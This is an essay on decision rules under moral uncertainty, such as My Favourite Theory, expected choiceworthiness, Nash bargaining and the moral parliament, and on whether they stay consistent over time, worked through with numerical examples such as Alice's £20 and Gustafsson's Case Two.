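# Rules for acting under moral uncertainty that are inconsistent over time, and whether they give an agent reason to rewrite itself

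## Moral uncertainty, the rules for acting under it, and consistency over time

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, not about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces it with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether buying the meal is morally permissible.

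Alice still has to do something with the £20. A rule for acting under moral uncertainty picks an option based on her degrees of belief in the moral theories she finds plausible and on how those theories rank her options. Some philosophers deny that she needs such a rule. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman defend a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism, on which what Alice ought to do depends on the moral truth and her factual beliefs, but not on her moral doubts. The usual reply is that she has no way to look up the moral truth, and that a person who does what she believes is right deserves some credit. Writers who propose rules mostly take this reply for granted and argue about which rule is best.

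Much of that argument concerns single decisions. But agents make decisions in sequence, and their beliefs can change in between. A rule that looks sensible for a single decision about a £20 note can recommend a plan on Monday and then recommend abandoning it on Tuesday.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and exchange rates

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. If Alice is sure that exactly one of two theories is true, her credences in them add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. Some theories only rank options. Others also determine how much more choiceworthy one option is than another, so we can write choiceworthiness as a number.

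As with temperatures, ratios of differences between these numbers are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are conventions, so doubling every number a theory assigns doesn't change the theory. This does no harm within one theory, but to weigh three units on one theory against one unit on another, Alice needs an exchange rate, also called an intertheoretic comparison. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) compares the problem with changing pounds into euros, which requires an exchange rate but not a world currency. Moral theories typically come without such a rate. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. If one unit of the total is equated with one unit of the average, the average view has almost no influence on most choices, but any other rate looks arbitrary.

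Ted Lockhart proposes fixing the exchange rate between moral theories by treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. This sets the rate separately for each decision, so the rate between the same two theories can change over time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead equalise the variance of the values each theory assigns across all possible options. This gives one standing rate but requires some way of measuring the set of those options.

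### Four rules and one £20 note

The numbers in a two-option case of Gustafsson's fit Alice well. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a modest theory, on which she may spend her money largely as she likes, and 0.4 in a demanding one.

| | Modest theory (0.6) | Demanding theory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat out | 5 | 1 |
| Buy the nets | 4 | 4 |

**My Favourite Theory** is the rule of doing what the theory with the highest credence recommends, so Alice eats out. Most of its appeal is that it needs no exchange rate. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) also argued that the rule gives consistent choices over time, but Gustafsson later gave up that defence. The standard complaint is that the rule ignores stakes, since the options are three units apart on the demanding theory and only one unit apart on the modest theory. The rule is also sensitive to how Alice counts theories.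 If her modest theory is really two variants that sometimes disagree, with credence 0.3 each, the demanding theory becomes her favourite and she buys the nets.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness**, or MEC, treats moral uncertainty just as expected utility theory treats uncertainty about the weather. Where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$ on that theory, the agent picks the option with the highest

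$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(A).$$

Eating out scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and the nets score 4, so Alice buys the nets. But this assumes that a unit of value is worth the same on both theories. Suppose a unit on the demanding theory is worth $k$ units on the modest one. The nets then score higher only if 0.4 × 3$k$ is more than 0.6, which means $k$ must be above one half. If $k$ is below one half, the same rule and credences tell her to eat out. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes both this difficulty and the tendency of high-stakes theories to outweigh the rest to the source of the numbers. Makins would have Alice ask how much she desires an option supposing a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it.

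**Nash bargaining** avoids exchange rates by another route. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the theories as parties to a negotiation. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied bargaining theory to the problem. A bargain needs a disagreement point, the outcome assumed if the parties fail to agree. Write $u_i(a)$ for the value of option $a$ on theory $i$ and $d_i$ for the value of the disagreement point on that theory. The asymmetric Nash solution is the option that maximises

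$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

the product of the gains over disagreement, each raised to the power of the credence behind it. Change the units of one theory and every product changes by the same factor, so the winner stays put.

Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks between them broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for this outcome. The "anti-utopia" point gives each theory the lowest value it assigns to any available option. The "random dictator" point uses a lottery weighted by credence to pick the theory whose preferred option is chosen. A third candidate is an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

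With the anti-utopia point, Alice's disagreement values are 4 on the modest theory and 1 on the demanding one. If she eats out with probability $q$ and buys the nets otherwise, the gains are $q$ and 3(1 − $q$), and the product $q^{0.6}\,(3(1-q))^{0.4}$ peaks at $q$ = 0.6. So under the rule she should hold a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the meal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that in every case with two theories, two options and this disagreement point, the solution is a lottery weighted by the credences, whatever the stakes. Either option taken for certain has a product of zero, because it leaves one theory with no gain. If the disagreement point is instead leaving the £20 in a drawer, which both theories value at 0, the product is 4 for the nets and about 2.6 for the meal. No lottery does better than the nets, so Alice buys them outright. Arguably, much of what depended on the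 exchange rate now depends on the choice of disagreement point.

The preference for lotteries is itself odd. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), an economics paper, argues that a decision maker who maximises expected utility would randomise between outcomes only if she were indifferent between them, and concludes that the Nash solution is not rational. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the broken axiom as an objection, since any real rival to MEC has to break one. They still tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC.

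**The moral parliament** is older and looser. Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that drew on joint work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Without that false belief, a bloc with 51 per cent of the votes would have no reason to bargain with the others. Bostrom called the model a metaphor, not literally correct and somewhat under-determined.

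If Alice has a hundred delegates and the £20 is the only issue, they have nothing to trade, so 60 vote for the meal, 40 vote for the nets, and she eats out. (Nash bargaining with the anti-utopia point actually recommends the lottery that the delegates believe in.) Suppose there is a second issue, whether she should give up her Sunday to volunteer, and the modest delegates care far more about the Sunday than about the £20, while the demanding delegates care more about the nets. The 40 can now offer to vote for a free Sunday in return for the nets, and all the delegates believe that those extra votes would raise the chance of a free Sunday from 60 per cent to certainty. The model's appeal is that a theory with little credence can still prevail where its stakes are high, by giving way elsewhere.

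### A hotel room without a television

Consistency over time is easiest to see in a case that doesn't involve morality. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes a guest who knows he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a room without a television. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Schelling writes of his own case about dessert, cigarettes and late films, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

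A decision tree uses squares for choices, circles for points where chance or news intervenes, and branches for what can follow. The guest's tree has two squares. At the desk he chooses either an ordinary room or, for a fee, one with the television disconnected. If he takes the ordinary room, he chooses at eleven that night whether to watch or sleep. A plan states what to choose at every square he might reach, for example "ordinary room, then sleep".

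Suppose that at the desk he values a full night's sleep at 10 and a night with the film at 4, and the fee costs him 2. At eleven, with the film about to start, he values the film at 8 and sleep at 5. His best plan at the desk is to take the ordinary room and then sleep, which is worth 10. But at eleven he watches the film, which he valued at only 4 when he was at the desk. A rule or a set of preferences is dynamically consistent (also called time-consistent) if at each later choice it still recommends what its original plan prescribes for that choice. His preferences are not dynamically consistent, because at eleven they recommend the film when the plan prescribes sleep.

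Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) centres on whether a person who has planned his spending will keep to the plan even if everything turns out as expected. In general he won't. The exception in Strotz's model is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate. Anyone else who foresees the problem can either bind himself, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out.

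Later writers sort agents by how they handle this. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now, ignoring that they will depart from it. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and picks whatever is best given those predictions. A resolute chooser keeps to the original plan without being forced, even when another option has come to look better. By the desk's calculation, the naive guest ends up with 4 and the sophisticated guest, who pays the fee, with 8. The resolute guest gets 10, if such a guest is possible. Decision theorists dispute whether one is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* expresses doubt that choosing against one's current preferences makes sense.

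The guest's values change between the desk and eleven o'clock, but a plan can also fail when values stay fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* discusses an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Somebody must give one indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie, and thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose between them. Bobbie wins the toss. If the decider now considers only what can still happen, the situation is the same as before the toss, and tossing again looks best. The same holds after every toss, so this decider never carries out the plan to toss and then abide by the result.

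A decider who does abide because Robbie has had his chance gives weight to a branch of the tree that nobody can reach any more. This violates separability, the requirement that a choice not depend on options that can no longer be reached. (Bradley and Stefánsson call this requirement Consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the moral theory of that name.) Anyone who prefers a lottery to each of its possible results, and who values a plan only by its possible results and their chances, must give up either separability or dynamic consistency. Alice's 60–40 lottery between the meal and the nets puts her in this position.

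### Learning, lapsing, and plans that every theory ranks lower

Changing a choice in response to new evidence isn't inconsistent, though people sometimes call it that. Suppose that before spending her £20 Alice will hear a lecture on duties to strangers. She thinks it equally likely that the lecture will raise her credence in the modest theory from 0.6 to 0.8 and that it will lower it to 0.4. (The two must average 0.6, because if she expected her credence to rise or fall on balance, she should change it now.) She follows MEC and treats a unit of value on one theory as equal to a unit on the other. Buying the nets scores 4 either way, while eating out scores 4.2 at a credence of 0.8 and 2.6 at 0.4. Her best plan is therefore to eat out if her credence rises and buy the nets if it falls. This plan is worth 4.1, the average of 4.2 and 4, which is slightly more than buying the nets regardless.

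If she then hears the lecture, changes her mind and eats out, she has done what she planned, so she is not being inconsistent, even though she would have chosen differently without the lecture. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, identifies the dynamic consistency of expected utility with the law of iterated expectation, which says that today's expectation equals the average of the expectations one might have after the news. For the same reason, an expected utility maximiser who updates in the standard Bayesian way never has reason to turn down free evidence, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Rules that don't maximise an expectation lack this guarantee.

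A lapse is a departure from the plan by an agent who has learned nothing that the plan had not already provided for. The guest at eleven o'clock is the model case, since he has the same information he had at the desk and acts against the plan anyway. Schelling excludes ordinary changes of mood. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer has no wish to ski when she books it, but she wants her winter preferences to govern the winter, so she has no future preference to bind herself against.

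An agent can stick to her plan and still commit a separate fault, which is to follow a plan that every theory ranks below another available one. Suppose Alice has equal credence in three theories. From best to worst, T1 ranks three charities A, B, C; T2 ranks them B, C, A; and T3 ranks them C, A, B. She has pledged £20 to C, and each switch costs £1. Her rule is to choose whichever of two options is more likely to be right. Two of the three theories put B above C, so she switches to B. Two put A above B, so she switches to A. Two put C above A, so she switches back to C, with £17 left. Every theory ranks this below leaving the £20 with C, yet she could have planned all three switches in advance and carried them out exactly. Gustafsson and Torpman used cycles like this one to argue against her rule.

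Conversely, an agent may depart from its original plan and take a course of action that one theory prefers to the plan. If no third plan does better than that course on every theory, the agent's only fault is departing from its plan.

Even in a single choice, some rules can favor one option over another that every theory ranks higher. *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines a class of rules that let the context of a decision shift the agent's credences in the theories, and shows that they can have this result. Suppose option *a* scores 3 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while option *b* scores 4 and 2. If the context puts all the weight on the first theory when the agent evaluates *a*, and all of it on the second when she evaluates *b*, then *a* wins by 3 to 2.

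When a plan's results depend on news, we need a number for the plan's value under a theory to decide whether that theory ranks it lower, and there are two ways to calculate one. The pooled expectation uses the agent's overall credences about the news. Under the modest theory, Alice's lecture plan is then worth half of 5 plus half of 4, or 4.5. The theory-conditional expectation is calculated on the supposition that the theory is true. If the modest theory is true, the lecture is more likely to support it, with a chance of two thirds (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6), and the plan is worth about 4.67. Under the demanding theory, the pooled figure is 2.5 and the theory-conditional figure is 3.25. Weighting the theory-conditional figures by Alice's credences in the theories gives the earlier value of 4.1. Weighting the pooled figures gives 3.7, which doesn't match any value she would calculate for herself.

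Under Gustafsson's test, an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a greater expectation conditional on each theory in which she has any credence. Because the test compares plans only within each theory, a defender of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss it for relying on exchange rates between theories.

### The test

Any rule and any tree can go through the same four steps.

1. At the start, find the plan that the rule ranks highest among those available.
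2. Go to each later choice the agent could reach and apply the rule afresh, with the credences and options the agent would have there.
3. Compare the two. Where they differ, check whether the agent has lapsed or only learned something, and whether another available plan beats the actual course on every theory.
4. Ask what the agent would pay, at the start, to make the later choices match the plan.

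Closing the gap is worth up to 6 to the hotel guest, the difference between 10 and 4. An agent with moral doubts has no common unit like this, but the limit can be stated separately for each theory, as the largest loss on that theory's own scale that would still leave the agent better off for having closed the gap. If the limit is above zero on every theory, the agent has reason to accept some loss to close the gap, whichever theory is true. If it is above zero on only one, then accepting a loss is itself a contested moral choice, and the agent has to make it using the same rule that produced the gap. The agent might close the gap by having a television disconnected or making a promise to a friend. An agent that can edit its own decision rule or values might close it that way instead.

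## Following the most credible theory when a new argument is expected

My Favourite Theory will probably do well on this test. At any given moment it follows a single moral theory, so the agent ranks options consistently as long as that theory does. Gustafsson and Torpman used money pumps to argue for this point as part of their 2014 defence of the rule. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than they had at the start, even though the agent's own rule recommends each trade. Alice's three switches between charities were a moral money pump.

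The rule she used there, choosing whichever option is more likely to be right, is called My Favourite Option. If she had given T1 slightly more credence than the other theories and followed My Favourite Theory, she would have switched to B, then to A, and then stopped, because T1 ranks A first. An agent whose favourite theory ranks options in a circle would still lose money, but Gustafsson blames the theory for that, not the rule.

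Some philosophers think that rules with circular rankings can survive this objection. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which concerns agents who can't tell what most of the effects of their acts will be, proposes two such rules and extends them from single choices to sequences in a way that avoids the pumps. A similar change might also protect My Favourite Option. My Favourite Theory is immune to pumps only while the same theory remains the most credible, and an agent who keeps thinking about ethics should expect the most credible theory to change.

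### Case Two

In 2022 Gustafsson withdrew the claim of consistency because of an example he calls Case Two. An agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, both of which require her to choose the option with the best outcome. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of the theories, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory by *e*, where *e* is less than 1/4. If *e* = 0.1, her credence will be 0.6 in the favoured theory and 0.4 in the other.

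The direction of the news also determines which choice she will face. In each case she can go "up" or "down", and the options have these values:

| | On T1 | On T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, after news for T1 | 5 | 1 |
| Up, after news for T2 | 1 | 5 |
| Down, after either | 4 | 4 |

After news favouring T1, she has the same numbers and credences that Alice had for the meal and the bed nets. My Favourite Theory tells her to go up, since T1 is the most credible theory and 5 is more than 4. After news favouring T2, it also tells her to go up, because T2 is the most credible. Anyone who follows the rule therefore follows the plan of going up either way.

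To find what that plan is worth if T1 is true, we need the chance that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true. Imagine a hundred agents in this position. Fifty of them read an argument for T1, and since a credence of 0.6 is then appropriate, T1 is true for 30 of those fifty. The other fifty read an argument for T2, and T1 is true for 20 of them. So T1 is true for fifty agents altogether, and 30 of those fifty got news in its favour:

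$$P(\text{news for T1} \mid \text{T1}) = \frac{P(\text{T1} \mid \text{news for T1}) \times P(\text{news for T1})}{P(\text{T1})} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

The overall chance that the paper will support T1 is only 0.5. It is higher if T1 is true, because the argument is evidence, and evidence for a theory is more likely to turn up if the theory is true. If the paper were just as likely to support T1 when T1 is false, reading it would give the agent no reason to change her mind.

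The theory-conditional expectation of going up both times is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1. By symmetry it is also 3.4 on T2. Going down both times is worth 4 on each. The same method gives the values of the two remaining plans:

| Plan | If T1 is true | If T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Up both times | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Down both times | 4 | 4 |
| Up only after news for T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Up only after news for T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

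So the agent can be certain, before reading the new argument, that another plan has a better expectation whichever theory is true. Her plan violates what Gustafsson calls the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance, which rules out a plan if there is another that every theory ranks higher. His strong version also rules out a plan if another does at least as well on every theory and better on at least one, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

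This is a milder fault than falling for a money pump, which is sure to leave the victim with less. This agent may get lucky and receive 5 when going down would have given her 4. But she gives up expected value on every theory, with no compensating benefit on any of them.

On T1, going up gains 1 if the news favours T1 and loses 3 if the news favours T2. Both amounts are measured on T1's own scale, so the result doesn't depend on exchange rates between the theories.

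The agent has also lapsed. If she applies My Favourite Theory to whole plans at the start, it permits T1's best plan or T2's best plan, since the two theories are tied. T1's best plan is to go up only after news that favours T1. If she adopts that plan and the news favours T2, the plan prescribes going down but the rule now recommends going up, although the plan already covered this case. Following the rule at each choice leads her to a course that both theories rank third out of four. On either theory, she would do better to accept any loss smaller than 0.6 if that guaranteed she would go down both times.

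How easily this happens depends on the strength of the news. Suppose that going up gains *g* on the newly favoured theory and loses *l* on the other one. Going up both times is then worse on both theories whenever

$$\frac{l}{g} > \frac{1/2 + e}{1/2 - e}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds on the favoured theory after the news. With *e* = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 and the loss is 3 times the gain, so the rule fails easily. If the agent's credence in that theory were 0.95 after the news, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain for the rule to fail.

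This makes the rule's old difficulty with counting theories look worse. Gustafsson and Torpman had answered that difficulty by counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a situation where their prescriptions differ. MacAskill objected with the example of someone almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more they matter, so she divides her credence among many versions, and utilitarianism becomes her favourite even though it has less credence than all of them together. Gustafsson still stands by the 2014 answer. In his view, an objector who says the versions belong together has offered a better way of counting, which My Favourite Theory can adopt. But the more finely an agent divides her theories, the closer in credence the leading ones are likely to be, and the weaker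 the news that can change the favourite. When the news is weak, modest differences in stakes are enough to make the rule fail.

Minor changes to the rule don't solve the problem. The 2014 version had extra clauses for ties, but neither of the later choices in Case Two involves a tie. Christian Tarsney's variant groups theories whose values can be compared and then follows the most credible group, which changes nothing if T1 and T2 belong to different groups. Gustafsson also answers a possible objection that it is odd to assess plans at a point where the agent has nothing to choose. He adds an earlier choice between this decision tree and an exact copy of it, and the problem recurs.

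### Counting votes, ranking options and rescaling values

Several other rules avoid taking exchange rates from outside the choice, and they all go up in Case Two. My Favourite Option goes up because, after either piece of news, going up has a 0.6 chance of being right.

The Borda rule, which MacAskill adapted from a voting method, gives an option one point under each theory for every available option that is worse and subtracts one for every option that is better. It then weights these scores by the agent's credence in each theory and adds them up. Going up scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and going down scores −0.2.

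A rule related to Lockhart's proposal rescales each theory so that the best available option is worth 1 and the worst 0. Going up then has an expected value of 0.6, and going down 0.4. Variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same variance (the average squared distance of its values from their mean), can also be restricted to the available options. With only two options, equal variance means an equal gap between best and worst, so this method agrees with the previous rule.

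These last two rules involve an exchange rate, but the rate changes with the choice. After news for T1, one unit on T1 counts as much as three on T2, and after news for T2 it's the other way round. An agent who maximised expected choiceworthiness at one fixed rate would satisfy the dominance principle.

A defender could widen the comparison to all possible options, so that the rate stays fixed. Gustafsson replies that there seem to be infinitely many, which leaves most Borda scores undefined, and that some theories set no upper limit on value. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no best possible option, since any outcome could contain more happiness. When using variance, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by assigning probabilities to the possible options. Gustafsson argues that if those probabilities reflect the options the agent now expects to face, the original problem returns.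 If they come from her fundamental priors, the beliefs she would hold before any evidence, he finds it implausible that they should determine what she ought to do now.

Another way is to apply the Borda rule to the four plans available at the start. It does then choose going down both times, which scores 1 on each theory. Each of the two mixed plans scores 3 on one theory and −3 on the other, and going up both times scores −1 on each. But this approach violates separability, because what the agent should do after news for T1 depends on what she would have been offered after news for T2.

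### Stakes that don't depend on the news

In Case Two, oddly, a philosophy paper determines what the agent will be able to choose. Case Four removes this feature. She reads the paper first, and then a chance event with even odds, such as a coin toss, decides which of two choices she gets. In one, going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2. In the other, it is worth 1 on T1 and 7 on T2. Going down is always worth 6.

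My Favourite Theory now has her go up when the coin gives her the choice in which going up is worth 7 on her favourite, and down otherwise. Suppose T1 is true. With a chance of 0.6 the news supports T1, and she gets 7 or 6 depending on the coin, which averages 6.5. With a chance of 0.4 the news supports T2. She then goes down when going up would have been worth 7 on T1, and goes up when it is worth 1 on T1, for an average of 3.5. Altogether this comes to

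$$0.6 \times 6.5 + 0.4 \times 3.5 = 5.3,$$

and again the figure on T2 is the same. Always going down is worth 6 on both. The general formula is 5 + 3*e*, which stays below 6 as long as *e* is less than 1/3. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the two normalising rules lead to the same four choices, so the odd feature of Case Two was not the source of the trouble.

### Conditional credences and the angel's present

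Someone might still object to the 0.6 in these calculations. Before the paper arrives, the agent thinks news for T1 and news for T2 are equally likely, so perhaps she should use 0.5 under both theories. This gives the pooled expectation from the previous section. David Lewis's method of imaging makes the idea precise. To suppose that T1 is true, the agent moves her credence in each possible world where T1 is false to the most similar world where it is true. In Gustafsson's cases, this leaves the contents of the paper unchanged.

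Imaging doesn't rescue My Favourite Theory. With chances of 0.5, going up both times in Case Two is worth 3 on each theory, which is even further below 4. But a dominance principle may not be a fair test at all, and Gustafsson uses Case Three to argue that the imaged version is not. Here the news raises the favoured theory's credence to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 2 and 6. If units on the two theories are comparable, maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends going up after either piece of news, because 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Under imaging, though, going up both times is worth 3 on each theory and going down both times is worth 4, so maximising expected choiceworthiness violates the imaged principle even when the units are comparable. With conditional credences, going up is worth 4 and going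 down is worth 3, so there is no conflict.

A defender of My Favourite Theory can fairly object that this judges a test by whether its author's preferred rule passes. But conditional credences have independent support. In Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, an angel brings Heloise a box. The angel, who knows what is good and never lies, tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. From the squeal inside, she can tell that the box holds either an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2, and on Theory B the values are reversed. She has equal credence in the two theories, so she also thinks the two animals equally likely.

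The pooled expectation of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on both theories, so if Heloise used it she would leave the box shut, even though she is certain that opening it would be good. Conditional on Theory A the box contains an azzip, and conditional on Theory B it contains a buzzip, so opening it has an expected value of +1 conditional on either theory. Podgorski adds a devil who truthfully promises something very bad. Heloise's separate credences about animals and theories are the same for the devil's box, so any rule that uses only those credences must treat the two boxes alike.

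This seems a good reason to accept the conditional version of the principle. Podgorski also proposes a repaired version of My Favourite Theory, in which the agent follows her favourite theory using her credences conditional on that theory. The repair helps Heloise but makes no difference in Case Two, because by the time that agent chooses, she has read the paper and knows what each option will lead to.

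### Is there a rule without exchange rates that passes?

Gustafsson argues that any rule without exchange rates must violate either plan dominance or separability. When the agent faces a single choice after news for T1, he says, all anyone can report without exchange rates is that two theories disagree about two options and that one theory has slightly more credence. A conscientious person could then hardly do anything except follow the more credible theory and go up. If separability holds, she must also go up when this choice comes after a piece of news in Case Two, and by symmetry after the opposite news. The resulting plan, going up both times, violates plan dominance.

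No direct reply to this argument seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026. The step most open to doubt is the claim that she must go up in the single choice. She could toss a weighted coin, and *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a rule that can have this result. The rule gives each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and the theories may then trade. When the options can't be divided, the paper offers two versions. In one, a lottery picks which theory decides, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's credence in it, unless the theories agree on something better beforehand. In the other, the agent takes whichever option has the greatest chance of winning that lottery. The co-authors disagree about the lottery. In a trolley case where the agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory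 that favours pushing a man onto the track, it gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

After news for T1, no trade between the theories is possible, so the version without a lottery has the agent go up after either piece of news, which gives her an expectation of 3.4 on each theory. With the lottery, she goes up with a chance of 0.6 after either piece of news. Her expectation on each theory is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64, which is still less than 4. Any equal chance *q* of going up after either piece of news lowers her expectation by 0.6*q* on both theories, so she gets 4 only by going down for certain.

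A rule that uses only credences and rankings can't recommend that either, at least not in general. To do so, it would have to side with the less credible theory every time. If going up were instead worth 7 on the favoured theory and 3 on the other, going up both times would be worth 5.4 on each theory, but such a rule would still recommend going down, which is worth 4.

There is a better way out, which somewhat weakens the argument as Gustafsson states it. An agent can know more than how each theory ranks the options without having an exchange rate between the theories. Suppose both theories put the value of doing nothing at 0 in every choice, and the agent uses the Nash bargaining solution with doing nothing as the disagreement point. Then she goes down after either piece of news, just as Alice bought the nets when the disagreement point was leaving the £20 in a drawer. She uses no exchange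 rate and violates neither principle.

The escape works for these numbers but not for others. If going up is worth 9 on the favoured theory instead of 5, the Nash solution is a lottery that goes up with a chance of 0.48. This is worth about 4.86 on each theory, but going up for certain both times would be worth 5.8. Maximising the product of gains favours an even division between the theories at each choice, even where taking turns would be better on average by the lights of both. So the premise is too strong as stated, but this rule still violates plan dominance in this nearby case.

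Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, also arrives at exchange rates. The paper asks what a rule must be like if learning truths about how one ought to choose is never a disadvantage. If this holds whenever the agent could learn which theory is true, the rule must combine the evaluations that each theory gives conditional on its own truth. The simplest form of My Favourite Theory fails this requirement, because when the favourite is indifferent between two options, the agent ignores a unanimous preference among the other theories. If it also never hurts to learn something less complete, such as that one of three theories is false, then, given some technical conditions, the rule must rank options by a sum with one number for each theory. These numbers need not come from the theories, which may only rank options. But once an agent has them, they determine how large a gain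 on one theory makes up for a given loss on another, which is in effect an exchange rate.

Separability is the other premise an agent might give up. She could keep to the plan she made before the news, though Gustafsson objects that she would then be ignoring moral evidence. The decider who tossed a coin between Robbie and Bobbie shows that some people care about branches they can no longer reach. To set such cases aside, Gustafsson stipulates that T1 and T2 are both consequentialist theories. This restriction barely weakens the argument, because a rule for moral uncertainty should also work for agents who are uncertain only between consequentialist theories.

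Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may still be the best approach, even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, as long as the agent always uses the same ones. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, but admits that this wouldn't help anyone who is unsure.

### Theories that dislike risk

The dominance principle values every plan by its expectation, so it assumes the theories do the same. Some decision theorists think it can be rational to avoid risk even when the stakes are in units of value, and a moral theory might include that view. In an example of Russell's, Rico has credence in a theory that uses ordinary expected value and in a risk-averse one that squares the chance of each gain. He can pass, which is worth 23, or gamble. If the first theory is true, the gamble is worth 23 for certain. If the risk-averse one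 is true, two fair coin flips determine whether the gamble pays 96, 0, 32 or 32, and the theory values it at (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

Now suppose Rico will see the first coin before choosing. If it lands heads, the gamble pays 96 or 0, which the risk-averse theory values at 24. If it lands tails, the gamble pays 32 for certain. In both cases the risk-averse theory now ranks gambling above passing and the other theory ranks them equally, so he gambles. But at the start, the risk-averse theory ranked the plan of gambling in both cases below passing, and the other theory ranked the two equally.

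Suppose the example changes slightly, so that passing is worth 23.1 on the expected-value theory and still 23 on the risk-averse one. An agent who has equal credence in the two theories and maximises expected choiceworthiness at a one-to-one exchange rate will gamble whichever way the coin lands, although both theories rank that plan below passing. So a fixed exchange rate protects an agent from this only if all her theories value plans by their expectations. My Favourite Theory does no better here. If the risk-averse theory is Rico's favourite, he plans to pass and then gambles whichever way the coin lands, just as he would if he were certain of that theory.

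## Maximising expected choiceworthiness with fixed and with shifting exchange rates

Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes the test if the agent keeps the same exchange rates throughout and updates her credences by Bayes' rule, which sets her new credence in a theory to her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned. The proof also shows where the rule fails when the rates change, as they do in several well-known versions.

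### Why the best choices make up the best plan

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, allow an option to be a whole plan as well as a single act, so MEC can rank plans. Take a tree in which the agent hears some news and then makes one choice. Write $n$ for the choice she reaches after a particular piece of news, and $\pi(n)$ for the option that plan $\pi$ prescribes there. Once she has settled her exchange rates, every outcome $o$ has a value $v_i(o)$ on theory $T_i$, and all these values are on one scale. The plan's expected choiceworthiness is its theory-conditional expectation on each theory, weighted by her credence in that theory:

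$$V(\pi) = \sum_i P(T_i) \sum_n P(n \mid T_i)\, v_i(\pi(n)).$$

The product $P(T_i)\,P(n \mid T_i)$ is the probability that $T_i$ is true and she reaches $n$, and so is $P(n)\,P(T_i \mid n)$. Replacing the first with the second and changing the order of the sums gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_n P(n) \sum_i P(T_i \mid n)\, v_i(\pi(n)) = \sum_n P(n)\, EC_n(\pi(n)).$$

If she updates by Bayes' rule, $P(T_i \mid n)$ is the credence she will have at $n$, so $EC_n(\pi(n))$ is the expected choiceworthiness she will then assign to the option the plan prescribes. The plan's value is therefore the average of these later values, weighted by the probability of each piece of news. What she would do after one piece of news affects only its own term in the average, so the plan with the highest value prescribes the best option at every choice, which is the option MEC will recommend when she arrives.

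The argument needs one more step for trees with several rounds of choices. Suppose the best plan led to some choice at which MEC ranked another continuation *d* units higher than the planned one. Substituting that continuation would leave every other branch unchanged and raise the plan's value by *d* times the chance of reaching that choice, so the original plan would not have been the best. The agent therefore never reaches a choice where MEC requires her to abandon the plan. Where two options tie, MEC permits both, and switching between them does not lower expected choiceworthiness.

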